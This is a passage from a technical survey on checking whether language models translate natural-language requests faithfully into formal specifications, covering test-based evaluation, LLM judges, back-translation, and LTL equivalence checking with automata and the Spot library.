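If the tests had included only acceptable cases, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 6 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the full tests, it scored 20 points below, because about a quarter of its specifications that would have passed also allowed something they shouldn't. In one task, the output had to be pairs of numbers with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

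Misunderstanding the problem doesn't explain most of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and asked it to solve them in Python. It solved 153 of them.

Some specifications that fail may be faithful, because the evaluator can run only part of the Verus language and any specification that doesn't compile fails. Compilation errors account for much of the open models' low scores. The limited language support probably doesn't make many tasks impossible, since at least one model passed every test on at least 86% of them.

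Agarwal and colleagues also compared the tests with an LLM judge. GPT-5.3-Codex used the problem statement and a few sample tests to grade the 527 of its own specifications that compiled.

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that failed the tests (25.7%). For each of these, there is a specific input or output that the specification gets wrong, which anyone can inspect. The 26 specifications that only the judge rejected are harder to interpret, because they may contain mistakes that the tests missed. Accuracy would be 68.1% according to the judge, compared with 63.8% according to the tests. These figures are close partly because the two kinds of disagreement offset each other. The results come from one model grading its own work, so another judge might miss more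 errors or fewer.

Adding more tests of the same kind would probably catch few additional errors. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how many failures a smaller test set would have found, and in most groups a few dozen tests would have caught nearly all of them. But the calculation includes only specifications that fail the full set, so it doesn't account for mistakes that none of the tests can expose.

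### Mistakes that the tests miss

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated those mistakes in *VerusEval* by combining tests with proofs. They had models write Verus contracts for 762 existing programs that already had reference contracts. The results included 7,081 contracts that Verus accepted and that they could evaluate. Tests on inputs and outputs rejected 1,672 of these (23.6%), while 4,749 passed every available test. The rest had missing or inconclusive tests.

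Wang and colleagues then tried to prove that each contract was equivalent to its reference. They succeeded for 3,000 of the 4,749 that had passed the tests (63.2%). Some of the other 1,749 may still be correct, because a proof attempt can fail even when two contracts are equivalent.

To find out which mistakes go undetected, they took contracts they had proved equivalent to the references and changed one condition in each. Each changed contract was provably stricter or looser than the original.

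| Change | Altered contracts | Caught by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Looser precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Looser postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stricter postcondition | 72 | 0 |

Some looser preconditions went undetected because the invalid inputs broke more than one rule. In one task, the contract required N to be positive and an array to have length N. Deleting the first rule should have let through inputs with N = 0, but every invalid input in the test set also broke a remaining rule, such as the length rule, so the altered contract still rejected them. To test a rule on its own, an invalid input must break only that rule.

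The tests caught none of the stricter postconditions because all the correct outputs came from a single program. One task was to return a shortest list from a collection. If two lists tie, either is correct, but a program might always return the first. A postcondition that requires the first one would then pass every test, even though it rules out other correct programs. To catch it, the tests need correct outputs from programs that break ties differently. Codeforces hacks can supply some of these outputs, because an attacked program may give an unusual answer that the site's checker accepts.

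## Back-translation and round trips

Scenario tests require someone to collect labelled behaviours for each request. A language model can grade a specification without them. The simplest method is direct judging, in which the model reads the request and the specification and judges whether they match. This takes only one call, but Rosa and colleagues' planning critic and the judge in Verus-SpecGym both made many mistakes.

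Amster and colleagues argue that reading the request biases the judge. If the request is to sort a list, for example, the judge may assume that the specification matches it and overlook a missing condition. In back-translation, one model describes the specification in English without seeing the request, and the description is compared with the request afterwards.

### Three designs

Researchers use back-translation in three ways, which differ in where they start and what they compare.

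| Design | Steps | Final comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English comparison | request → formula → English | the new English text with the request |
| Double formalization | request → formula → English → second formula | the two formulas |
| Formula recovery | known formula → English → new formula | the new formula with the known one |

Suppose a model translates "visit a, then b" as `F a and F b`, which loses the order. An accurate back-translation would be "the robot visits a and b, in either order". A judge comparing this sentence with the original request can easily see the error. But the judge can miss it if the back-translator writes "visits a and then b", or if it writes "visits a and b" and the judge assumes an order.

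Double formalization accepts the error even if every later step is accurate. The last step turns "a and b, in either order" into `F a and F b` again, and a solver confirms that the formulas are equivalent. The same happens with any first formula, right or wrong, because accurately describing a formula and then accurately formalizing the description preserves its meaning. A disagreement therefore reveals a mistake in one of the two later steps, or an ambiguous back-translation. It is only indirect evidence about the first formula, the one the user cares about, but it may still be useful because a requirement that leads a model to make one mistake is likely to lead to another.

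Formula recovery starts from a program-generated formula and uses it as the reference. It therefore measures how well a model translates in general, not whether it translated a particular user's request correctly. If the model's description of `F(a and F b)` leaves out the order of `a` and `b`, the new formula will usually leave it out too, and the solver will find the difference. The error goes undetected only if the translation back into a formula happens to restore the original meaning.

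### Recovering a known formula

*Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett et al., 2024) introduces the AutoEval benchmark. A program generates propositional formulas, first-order formulas and regular expressions, and the model under test describes each one in English. In a fresh context, the same model translates the description back, and a separate program checks whether the result is equivalent to the original. First-order equivalence is undecidable in general, but only 0.66% of the results involved a timeout.

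A program writes the formulas, so the benchmark needs no human labels and can produce new tasks for each new model. None of the 17 models that Karia and colleagues tested recovered more than half of the logical formulas with over 20 operators, except in one restricted format that the researchers had used to tune the prompts. These models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

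Karia and colleagues also estimate how often a model describes a formula wrongly but recovers it anyway. They give the probability as

(1 − p_I)(1 − p_A)p_H

Here p_I is the probability that the model describes the formula accurately, and p_A is the probability that it formalizes a description accurately. The last term, p_H, is the probability that a mistaken formalization of a wrong description restores the original meaning. (The paper defines p_H more loosely, as the probability of getting back to the original formula from a wrong description. That already includes the second mistake, so the middle factor would count it twice.)

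If p_I = p_A = 0.9 and p_H = 0.1, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one false acceptance per thousand formulas. Karia and colleagues extend the formula to repeated round trips by raising it to the power of the number of trips, so two trips would lower the probability to one in a million.

This calculation assumes that a mistake in the description doesn't make a matching mistake in the formalization more likely. That is doubtful, because one model performs both steps. In the regular expression `01*`, for example, the star applies only to the 1, so the pattern means a 0 followed by any number of 1s. A model that applies the star to both digits would describe the pattern as "any number of repetitions of 01". It would then formalize that description as `01*`, the original expression. The second mistake undoes the first, and further round trips would repeat both mistakes.

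Suppose one in five wrong descriptions comes from a consistent misreading like this, while the rest behave as the formula assumes. The probability of a false acceptance is then

0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0208

That is about 21 times the original estimate. Karia and colleagues report that models often misunderstood operator precedence, so misreadings of this kind occur, but failed round trips reveal only the inconsistent ones. The paper cites the correlation between AutoEval scores and scores on other benchmarks, 0.7 or higher for several of them, as evidence that false acceptances are rare. But scores can correlate well even if false acceptances inflate all of them.

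False rejections are probably a bigger problem. With the values above, the model gets both steps right only 81% of the time, so its score would be about 81% even though it formalizes 90% of descriptions correctly. The descriptions are also more precise than the requests people usually write, because the prompt asks for text from which a reader could reconstruct the formula.

### Formalizing the same rule twice

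Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied double formalization to 227 rules from Texas statutes, 150 on traffic and 77 on wildlife. The rules had no reference formulas. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated the rules into first-order logic, using a fixed list of predicates for each subject. The SMT solver Z3 then compared each rule's first and second formulas, always in less than a second.

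When the formulas disagreed, a model read the rule, both formulas and the back-translation, and named the first step that had gone wrong. The system redid that step with the model's explanation in the prompt, reran any later steps and checked again. It made up to three repairs per rule.

Amrollahi and colleagues also measured drift, which here means a mismatch between the rule and its back-translation. They compared the two texts using a small language model trained to recognise whether one sentence implies another. They counted a rule as drifting if the model classified the texts as contradictory or unrelated.

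| Rules and model | Formulas agreed before repair | Formulas agreed after repair | Drift where they agreed, after repair | Drift in the rest, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

In every row, drift was less common where the formulas agreed. Across all four rows, drift occurred in 57 of the 378 cases where they agreed (15.1%) and in 23 of the other 75 (30.7%). But 57 of the 80 drifting cases still passed the check.

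Repair improved agreement much more than it reduced drift. Across the four rows, agreement rose from 57% to 83%, while the overall drift rate fell only from 19.0% to 17.7%. One reason may be that many repairs never changed the first formula. When Claude diagnosed its own failures, it attributed them to a later step about three-quarters of the time for traffic rules and two-thirds for wildlife rules. Redoing a later step can make the formulas agree without changing the first formula, which is the one the user receives.

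When the prompt said to examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault, GPT placed the fault in the first step in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses. Amrollahi and colleagues then changed the prompt to consider all the steps together, and the share of first diagnoses that placed the fault in the first step fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. Such a large change suggests that the model often couldn't locate the fault.

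The link between agreement and drift is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures use the same back-translation. Even if the first formula is correct, a poor back-translation can make the second formula differ from it and the English text differ from the rule.

For more direct evidence, one of the researchers, who is trained in formal methods, judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing whether they had passed.

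| Result of the check | Faithful | One detail wrong | Seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas agreed (14 rules) | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Formulas disagreed (11 rules) | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The faithful share was 93% where the formulas agreed and 73% where they disagreed, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. If agreement had nothing to do with faithfulness, a split at least this favourable to the check would still occur about 21% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly 66% to 100% and 39% to 94%, overlap widely. The sample also contained no seriously wrong formulas, so it can't show whether the check catches them.

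In the sample, 8 of the 11 formulas that failed were faithful, so disagreement does not prove that a translation is bad. A faithful formula can fail when, for example, a rule suspends a duty under some condition. The back-translation may restate this exception as a positive rule, and the second formula then encodes the opposite meaning. Amrollahi and colleagues found four patterns among 26 rules that no repair method could fix: exceptions, missing predicates, nested combinations of "and" and "or", and numerical limits that depend on another condition.

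### Comparing two English texts

Amster and colleagues tested English comparison on 3,234 pairs, each containing a request and a formal text. The formal texts are 362 Dafny contracts and 2,872 theorem statements for the proof checkers Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

Benchmarks of this kind usually create mismatched pairs by introducing errors into correct ones. A judge can then do well just by noticing which texts look edited. Clover, an earlier system that also compares the original with a description written without seeing it, used only unedited contracts as its correct examples. It accepted all 60 of them but rejected only 40% to 70% of the contracts in each incorrect group.

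To remove this clue, Amster and colleagues added 1,029 controls, which are specifications rewritten without changing their meaning. For example, some add a double negation and others merge two postconditions. Controls make up more than half of the 1,854 faithful pairs. For Dafny and Lean, a verifier proved each rewrite equivalent to the original. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers used only rules that preserve the meaning of any statement.

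Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations without seeing the requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared each one with the original request. For the baseline, Sonnet compared the request with the specification directly, in a single call. An informed version of that call also included the back-translation judge's list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. The scores below average the share of faithful pairs accepted (s) and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected (1 − f), so a judge that accepts everything would score 50%.

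| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Informed single call | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the specification | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| Back-translation only | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

Back-translation alone beat the informed single call by 4.2 to 6.0 points, mostly because it produced fewer false rejections. On Lean, s rose from about 71% to 87%, but f also rose, from about 4% to 12%. For a translator that is right on 80% of requests, these rates would give a reported score of 57% with the single call and 72% with back-translation. Back-translation's score is closer to the true 80%, but the single call accepts only about a third as many wrong specifications, so it may be the better choice when a false acceptance is dangerous.

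These results don't quite fit the original argument for back-translation. On Lean, the single call mostly rejected correct specifications, whereas it should have accepted too many wrong ones if reading the request made the judge too ready to agree. A simpler explanation is that back-translation removes unfamiliar notation. The back-translator was instructed to ignore structure that carries no meaning, such as double negations, so the judge never saw that structure. The improvement also extended to specifications that nobody had rewritten, so it doesn't depend entirely on the controls.

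The evidence of bias is stronger for the back-translator. When Amster and colleagues showed it the request, the share of unfaithful pairs that the judge rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points, while acceptance of faithful pairs stayed the same or rose. The back-translator had apparently begun describing the request instead of the specification.

The benefit also depends on the judge. The researchers repeated the test with three other models, using the version in which the judge also sees the specification.

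| Judge | Informed single call | Change with back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 92.2% to 95.6% | −0.4 to +0.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% to 84.0% | +3.6 to +13.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without reasoning | 54.3% to 80.3% | +1.0 to +27.0 points |

Back-translation made almost no difference with Gemini, the strongest of these judges. Gemini's informed single call scored higher than Sonnet with back-translation in all four languages, so choosing a better judge helped more than adding back-translation. Sonnet had done better when it saw only the two English texts, and Gemini might too, but the study didn't test Gemini that way.

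The benchmark may also be too easy to distinguish between strong judges. Simple negations of the correct statement make up 92% of the unfaithful pairs in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and a negated theorem is much easier to spot than a missing condition. Each specification is also a single contract or theorem statement, short enough for a model to read in full.

### Why an earlier study favoured direct judging

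In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had reached the opposite conclusion. They compared automatic verdicts with human labels on Lean translations of proof problems from China's university entrance exam. They used DeepSeek-V3 for every role, including back-translator and judge.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Back-translation | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
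| LeanScorer, a clause-by-clause direct judge | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

Precision is the share of accepted translations that are faithful, and recall is the share of faithful translations that the method accepts, the same as s. F1 is their harmonic mean. On this reading, the direct judge accepted every faithful translation, while back-translation rejected half of them. (One sentence in the paper describes low recall as missing inconsistencies, which would reverse the meaning, but its later discussion of false positives fits the reading used here.)

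Part of the conflict with Amster and colleagues comes from the choice of metric. F1 gives no credit for rejecting a wrong translation and can be high for a judge that accepts everything. If 73% of the translations were faithful, accepting all of them would give exactly the direct judge's results. Precision and recall determine f once the share of faithful translations, c, is known:

f = sc(1 − precision) / (precision × (1 − c))

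Yu and colleagues don't give c for this comparison, but the formula shows how the methods would have ranked by the average that Amster and colleagues used.

| Share faithful (c) | Direct judge: f | Direct judge: average | Back-translation: f | Back-translation: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 82% | 4% | 73% |
| 70% | 86% | 57% | 9% | 71% |

The methods perform equally well when c is about 60%. Above that, back-translation would have performed better on the same data, so the two studies' findings may conflict less than the F1 scores suggest.

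The choice of metric can't fully explain the conflicting results, however. Back-translation was the stricter method in Yu and colleagues' test but the more lenient one on Lean in Amster and colleagues' test. The prompts probably account for some of this, because Amster and colleagues told the judge which differences were harmless and removed an earlier instruction to be strict. Without such guidance, a judge may treat any change of wording as a change of meaning.

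The direct judges also had different instructions. DeepSeek-V3 had to match the components of the two texts and explain its reasoning, while Sonnet could only answer yes or no. A fuller answer format would not necessarily have helped Sonnet. When Amster and colleagues removed the back-translation but kept the rest of the judge's prompt and format, the judge did worse than the informed single call in every language.

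The errors also differed in origin, with Amster and colleagues' mismatches coming from deliberate edits and those in Yu and colleagues' test from a model's own attempts at translation. In one of the paper's examples of a faulty translation, a sequence starts at position 1, but the Lean statement adds up the terms from position 0 to n − 1. A back-translator could easily describe that as "the sum of the first n terms", which matches the request and hides the mistake. In another example, the conclusion to be proved is also one of the assumptions, so the theorem is trivially true.

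LeanScorer, which did best in the comparison, doesn't use back-translation. One model call lists the conditions and conclusions in the request, and another rates how well the formal statement expresses each one. A single major inconsistency gives a score of zero, while minor ones lower it gradually. *FormalRx* (2026), which reimplemented LeanScorer, reports comparable performance. The method can still miss errors in how the clauses fit together. Some translations contained all the right conditions and conclusions but ended with the goal `True`, which is trivial to prove, and LeanScorer occasionally accepted them. Yu and colleagues excluded such cases from their later proving tests.

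### Clause coverage and confidence scores

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) combines back-translation with clause-by-clause comparison. Its tool, Monty, translates descriptions of Java methods into assertions that a program can test. A model checks whether every clause of the description appears in the back-translation and whether the back-translation adds anything. The model gives a score from −1 to 1, and Monty averages eight such scores, so it uses considerably more compute than one direct call.

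The researchers compared this score with simpler ones by measuring how often each rated a correct translation above an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. Direct judging reached 62.2%, a plain comparison of the two English texts 61.0%, and Monty's method 65.9%. Without the method's documentation and other context, Monty's result fell to 61.8%. The direct judge had such context but the plain comparison did not, so the 1.2-point gap between them doesn't show that back-translation was harmful.

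Even a weak score can help a system decide when to withhold an answer. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses back-translation this way for temporal logics. GPT-5.2 describes each formula in English, and GPT-5.4 rates how well the description matches the request in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. A second score is based on the largest group of equivalent formulas among five translations of the request.

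The table shows how often an incorrect translation looked more suspicious than a correct one. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and numerical measurements to LTL, while SpaTiaL adds spatial relations between objects.

| Score | Signal temporal logic | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 63.0% | 89.2% |
| Back-translation | 63.4% | 87.1% |
| Agreement among five translations | 65.5% | 86.7% |
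| Back-translation and agreement combined | 70.6% | 92.0% |

Back-translation was about as good as direct judging, and averaging several judge-based scores helped only slightly in signal temporal logic. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges make many of the same mistakes. Agreement among repeated translations adds different information because it detects requests for which the translator's output is uncertain, but it can't detect a mistake that the translator makes every time. In signal temporal logic, 37.5% of translations were wrong even when the repeated translations agreed, and back-translation could identify some of those errors.

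Wang and colleagues use translations whose correctness they already know to set the cutoff so that, on average, wrong translations that the system accepts make up no more than a chosen share of all requests. With a limit of 10%, the combined score accepted 34.7% of translations into signal temporal logic, compared with 28.0% for back-translation alone. Because the limit is a share of all requests, including those the system doesn't answer, about 29% of the formulas accepted using the combined score would be wrong if errors reached the full 10%. The method also assumes that new requests resemble those used to set the cutoff. When the researchers set the cutoff on requests of one difficulty and tested it on another, the error rate sometimes exceeded the limit, although a filter for unusual requests often brought it back down.

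## Equivalence checking in linear temporal logic

Back-translation depends on a language model reading two texts correctly. If a reference exists and both specifications are LTL formulas, no model or person has to interpret them, because an algorithm can decide whether any two LTL formulas are equivalent.

### Equivalence as a search for a disagreement

There are infinitely many traces, so a program can't compare two formulas on all of them, but it can search for a distinguishing trace, one on which the formulas disagree. If φ is the generated formula and ψ is the reference, such a trace must satisfy one of these:

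- `φ and not ψ`
- `ψ and not φ`

Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent exactly when φ ∧ ¬ψ and ψ ∧ ¬φ are both unsatisfiable, so an equivalence check consists of two satisfiability checks. Quansah and Bonnah tested their translations this way.

The two checks also show what kind of mistake the model made. If only `φ and not ψ` has a satisfying trace, the generated formula is too weak, because it allows something that the reference forbids. If only `ψ and not φ` has one, the generated formula is too strict. In the visiting example, the trace "b, then a" satisfies the unordered formula but not the ordered one, and every trace that satisfies the ordered formula also satisfies the unordered one, so the unordered formula is too weak. Testing the formulas on random traces takes less computation than this search, but it can easily miss such a difference.

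### Checking one pair step by step

Let r mean that a user asks for the printer, and g that the user gets it. The instruction "whenever the user asks for the printer, the user eventually gets it" corresponds to the response formula `G(r implies F g)`. Suppose a model writes `(G r) implies F g` instead. This misbracketed formula guarantees the printer only to a user who asks for it at every moment. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* (Duret-Lutz, 2026) demonstrates the algorithm on the same pair of formulas, written with p and q.

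To find out whether the misbracketed formula is too weak, the checker looks for a trace that satisfies it but violates the response formula.

The negation of the response formula is `F(r and G(not g))`, which means that at some moment the user asks for the printer and from then on never gets it. The checker negates the formula before translating it into an automaton, which adds only one symbol to the formula, because negating the automaton instead could make it exponentially larger.

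**Translate.** The checker turns each formula into a Büchi automaton, a graph with finitely many states that reads a trace one moment at a time. The automaton accepts a trace if some path through the graph passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Here are the automata for this pair:

| Formula | Starting state | Accepting state |
|---|---|---|
| `F(r and G(not g))` | *Waiting*: can stay here whatever happens, or move to *refused* when r is true and g is false | *Refused*: stays here while g is false, and has no legal move if g becomes true |
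| `(G r) implies F g` | *Open*: stays here while r is true and g is false, and otherwise moves to *settled* | *Settled*: stays here whatever happens |

The checker combines the two automata into one that runs both on the same trace. Each state of the combined automaton is a pair of states, one from each automaton, such as *waiting* and *open*. The combined automaton accepts a trace only if both automata accept it.

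**Test for emptiness.** An infinite path through a finite graph must revisit some state, so the combined automaton accepts some trace exactly when the search can reach a loop that passes through accepting states of both automata. Here the search finds such a loop at the pair *refused* and *settled*.

**Read off the counterexample.** The path to that loop gives the trace.

| Moment | r | g | State for the negated response formula | State for the misbracketed formula |
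|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | false | waiting → refused | open → open |
| 2 | false | false | refused → refused | open → settled |
| 3 and later | false | false | refused | settled |

In this trace, the user asks once and never gets the printer. The response formula fails, but the misbracketed formula holds because the user does not ask at every moment. Whenever two formulas differ in meaning, some counterexample has a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever, as this one does, so a program can print an infinite trace on one line.

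The opposite check looks for a trace that satisfies the response formula but violates the misbracketed one. The negation of the misbracketed formula is `G(r and not g)`, which means that the user asks for the printer at every moment and never gets it. Any such trace also violates the response formula, so the combined automaton has no accepting loop. The misbracketed formula is therefore strictly weaker than the response formula.

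### The cost of the search

The translation step can take a lot of time and memory because the automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula. For a request to visit n places in any order, the formula `F p1 and F p2 and ... and F pn` grows by only a few symbols with each place, but its automaton has to track which places the robot has already visited. It therefore needs at least 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for ten places and more than a million for twenty. If the request fixes the order, as in `F(p1 and F(p2 and ...))`, the automaton only has to track how far the robot has got, so n + 1 states are enough.

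Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that LTL satisfiability is either NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on the temporal operators, according to the summary in *The Complexity of Generalized Satisfiability for Linear Temporal Logic* by Bauland, Schneider and colleagues. It is NP-complete if the formulas use only `F` and `G`, and PSPACE-complete if they use `U`, or `F` together with `X`. Equivalence is also PSPACE-complete for full LTL. It cannot be easier than satisfiability, because a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to `false`.

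PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long it takes. An equivalence checker can stay within this limit by generating states as needed and then discarding them, though it then has to generate many of them repeatedly. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in the class. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in PSPACE, including all of NP, and few computer scientists expect such an algorithm to exist.

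In practice the checks are usually fast. Quansah and Bonnah used equivalence checking to test the program that converts their stylised English into LTL, and ran it on 15 million different formulas. A common explanation is that people rarely nest temporal operators more than two or three deep, but Demri and Schnoebelen (2002), in *The Complexity of Propositional Linear Temporal Logics in Simple Cases*, showed that this is not enough. Satisfiability remains PSPACE-complete at a depth of two, because a formula can trade depth for length. For example, `F(a and F(b and F c))` has three levels. Replacing `F c` with a new statement x gives

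`F(a and F(b and x)) and G(x iff F c)`

where the last part makes x true exactly when `F c` is. The new formula has two levels and is satisfiable exactly when the original is. The problem drops to NP-complete if there is no nesting at all. It becomes easy in theory if there is a fixed limit on both the depth and the number of basic statements.

Benchmark formulas tend to be small. Those in VLTL-Bench, by English and colleagues, have at most three basic statements and six levels of temporal operators. Even an exponential blow-up can be manageable for formulas this short.

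Many practical formulas are obligations, which combine safety and guarantee properties using "and", "or" and "not". A finite part of a trace is enough to show that a safety property such as `G(not a)` has failed, or that a guarantee property such as `F a` has succeeded. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) reports that obligations made up 40 of 55 widely used specification patterns, 16 of 25 formulas collected from the literature and at least 262 of 959 specifications from a competition. Their automata have a simple structure, which lets a program reduce each one to its smallest possible version in time polynomial in its size. Both visiting formulas are obligations, but the response formula is not, since no finite part of a trace can settle whether the user will always get the printer.

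### When traces end

The algorithm is simpler on finite traces. The automaton accepts a trace if it ends in an accepting state, so the checker only has to find a path to such a state, not a loop. De Giacomo and Vardi show in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that satisfiability is still PSPACE-complete, so the worst-case complexity is no better.

A checker built for infinite traces can also test equivalence on finite traces if the formulas are translated first. The translation adds an atomic proposition, which Duret-Lutz (2026), in *A note on the reduction from LTLf to LTL*, calls `alive`. It is true until the original trace ends and false forever afterwards. Each temporal operator is changed to ignore the moments after the end, so `F g` becomes `F(alive and g)` and `G r` becomes `G((not alive) or r)`. The translation also adds the condition `alive and (alive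 U G(not alive))`, which requires `alive` to be true at the start and eventually become false and stay false. Two formulas are equivalent on finite traces exactly when their translations are equivalent on infinite ones.

Whether two formulas are equivalent can depend on whether the checker assumes infinite or finite traces. On infinite traces, a robot that alternates forever between the kitchen and the hall satisfies `G F kitchen` but not `F G kitchen`, which requires it to stay in the kitchen from some moment on. On finite traces, the two formulas are equivalent because both depend only on whether the robot is in the kitchen in the last state. A finite-trace checker would therefore accept `F G kitchen` as a translation of "keep returning to the kitchen".

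The `X` operator is another source of wrong verdicts. De Giacomo and Vardi define `X p` as false in the last state because there is no next state. In Duret-Lutz's notation, `X p` is true there, and a separate operator requires a next state to exist. If a benchmark's references follow one convention and its checker follows the other, the checker can reject a correct formula or accept a wrong one.

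### Spot and a test on random formulas

Spot, which Quansah and Bonnah used for their checks, is an open-source library for LTL and automata. Duret-Lutz describes a web page that uses it to compare two formulas and display traces that distinguish them, and a command-line tool that selects the formulas in a list that are equivalent to a given one. In one demonstration, Spot generated random formulas and kept ten that were equivalent to `a U b`, including `b U (a U b)`, which exact match would have rejected.

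In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) used Spot to create a benchmark and to grade the answers. They were building a system that turns instructions into controllers for machines and wanted to know how well models translate complicated formulas. Spot generated random formulas and discarded any that were unsatisfiable, trivial or equivalent to one already in the set, which left 897. Rewriting some of these without changing their meaning added another 578.

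A program described each formula in stilted but exact English, and three language models each paraphrased the description. This produced 5,900 sentences, each paired with a reference formula, with placeholders such as `prop_1` as the basic statements. A translation counted as correct if Spot found it equivalent to the reference.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | A few examples |
|---|---|---|
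| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% |

Accuracy fell as the reference formula became more complex, and the size of its smallest Büchi automaton had the largest effect. With the other measures held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in that size cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half. The length of the English sentence had little effect. Larger automata also make equivalence checks slower, so models tended to do worst on the formulas that take longest to check.

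Random formulas are probably harder to translate than most real requirements because they weren't chosen to express anything sensible. Some failures may also have come from paraphrases that changed the meaning. Bayat and colleagues inspected a paraphrase only if every model had failed on it. They rewrote 29.3% of the paraphrases, which raised average accuracy by about ten percentage points. A faulty paraphrase would have escaped inspection if any model had produced the reference formula, so some correct translations may still count as wrong.

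Spot checks every combination of truth values for the basic statements, including combinations that can't occur in the system. Suppose a and b are separate rooms, and a model translates the robot command "visit a, then b" as `F(a and X F b)`, which requires the robot to visit b at a later moment than a. The reference, `F(a and F b)`, also allows both visits at the same moment. Spot therefore rejects the translation, although the robot can't be in both rooms at once. An evaluator can prevent this false rejection by adding `G(not(a and b))` to both satisfiability checks. Spot then compares the formulas only on traces in which the robot is never in both rooms at once.

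### Matching the basic statements

An equivalence check assumes that the two formulas use the same names for the same things. If a model writes `F(kitchen and F office)` and the reference is `F(a and F b)`, the checker treats the four names as unrelated and finds a counterexample, so the evaluator has to decide what each name refers to before running the check.

Many benchmarks avoid the problem with placeholders. A preliminary step called lifting replaces each phrase that describes a basic statement, so "find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping" becomes "prop1 and then prop2". The model translates this as `F(prop1 and F prop2)`. A robot can't act on that formula until grounding replaces the placeholders with conditions in its system. For the bookbag request, the result should be

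`F(search(backpack) and F deliver(backpack, loading_dock))`

A comparison that uses placeholders tests only how the model combined the statements. Grounded equivalence requires the statements to be right as well.

*GinSign* (December 2025) reports both scores for four translators on VLTL-Bench. NL2LTL prompts a general language model with templates, while the other three use trained translation models.

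| Setting and comparison | NL2LTL | NL2TL | Lang2LTL | GinSign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, placeholders | 43.6% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Traffic lights, grounded | 38.4% | 60.1% | 73.6% | 98.3% |
| Search and rescue, placeholders | 41.8% | 95.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Search and rescue, grounded | 35.4% | 54.4% | 59.0% | 93.4% |
| Warehouse, placeholders | 42.6% | 99.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
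| Warehouse, grounded | 26.2% | 46.2% | 38.8% | 95.0% |

NL2TL's grounded scores also depend on the GPT model that English and colleagues added to match its placeholders to conditions.

The three earlier translators score lowest on the warehouse domain because requests there often describe an object without using its official name. For example, "glass for alcoholic beverage" means `wine_glass`, and "long chair" means `bench`. Lang2LTL chooses the listed item whose numerical representation is most similar to that of the phrase, which works poorly when the wording is so different. GinSign first chooses the action, such as `deliver` or `search`, and then considers only objects and places of the right type for that action, which leaves fewer wrong answers.

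Small grounding errors add up because one wrong statement makes the whole formula wrong. English and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini grounded 77.3% of the individual statements in search and rescue correctly, but got every statement in a formula right only 60.4% of the time. This is about what one would expect if each formula had two statements and errors were independent, since 0.773² ≈ 0.60. Lang2LTL's scores fit the same pattern. Its F1 scores for individual statements in the three settings were 86.2%, 77.6% and 61.8%, and their squares (74%, 60% and 38%) are close to its grounded scores. The rule is rough, and GinSign does better than it predicts. But if it held for longer formulas, a translator that grounds 86% of statements correctly would get a five-statement formula right less than half the time.

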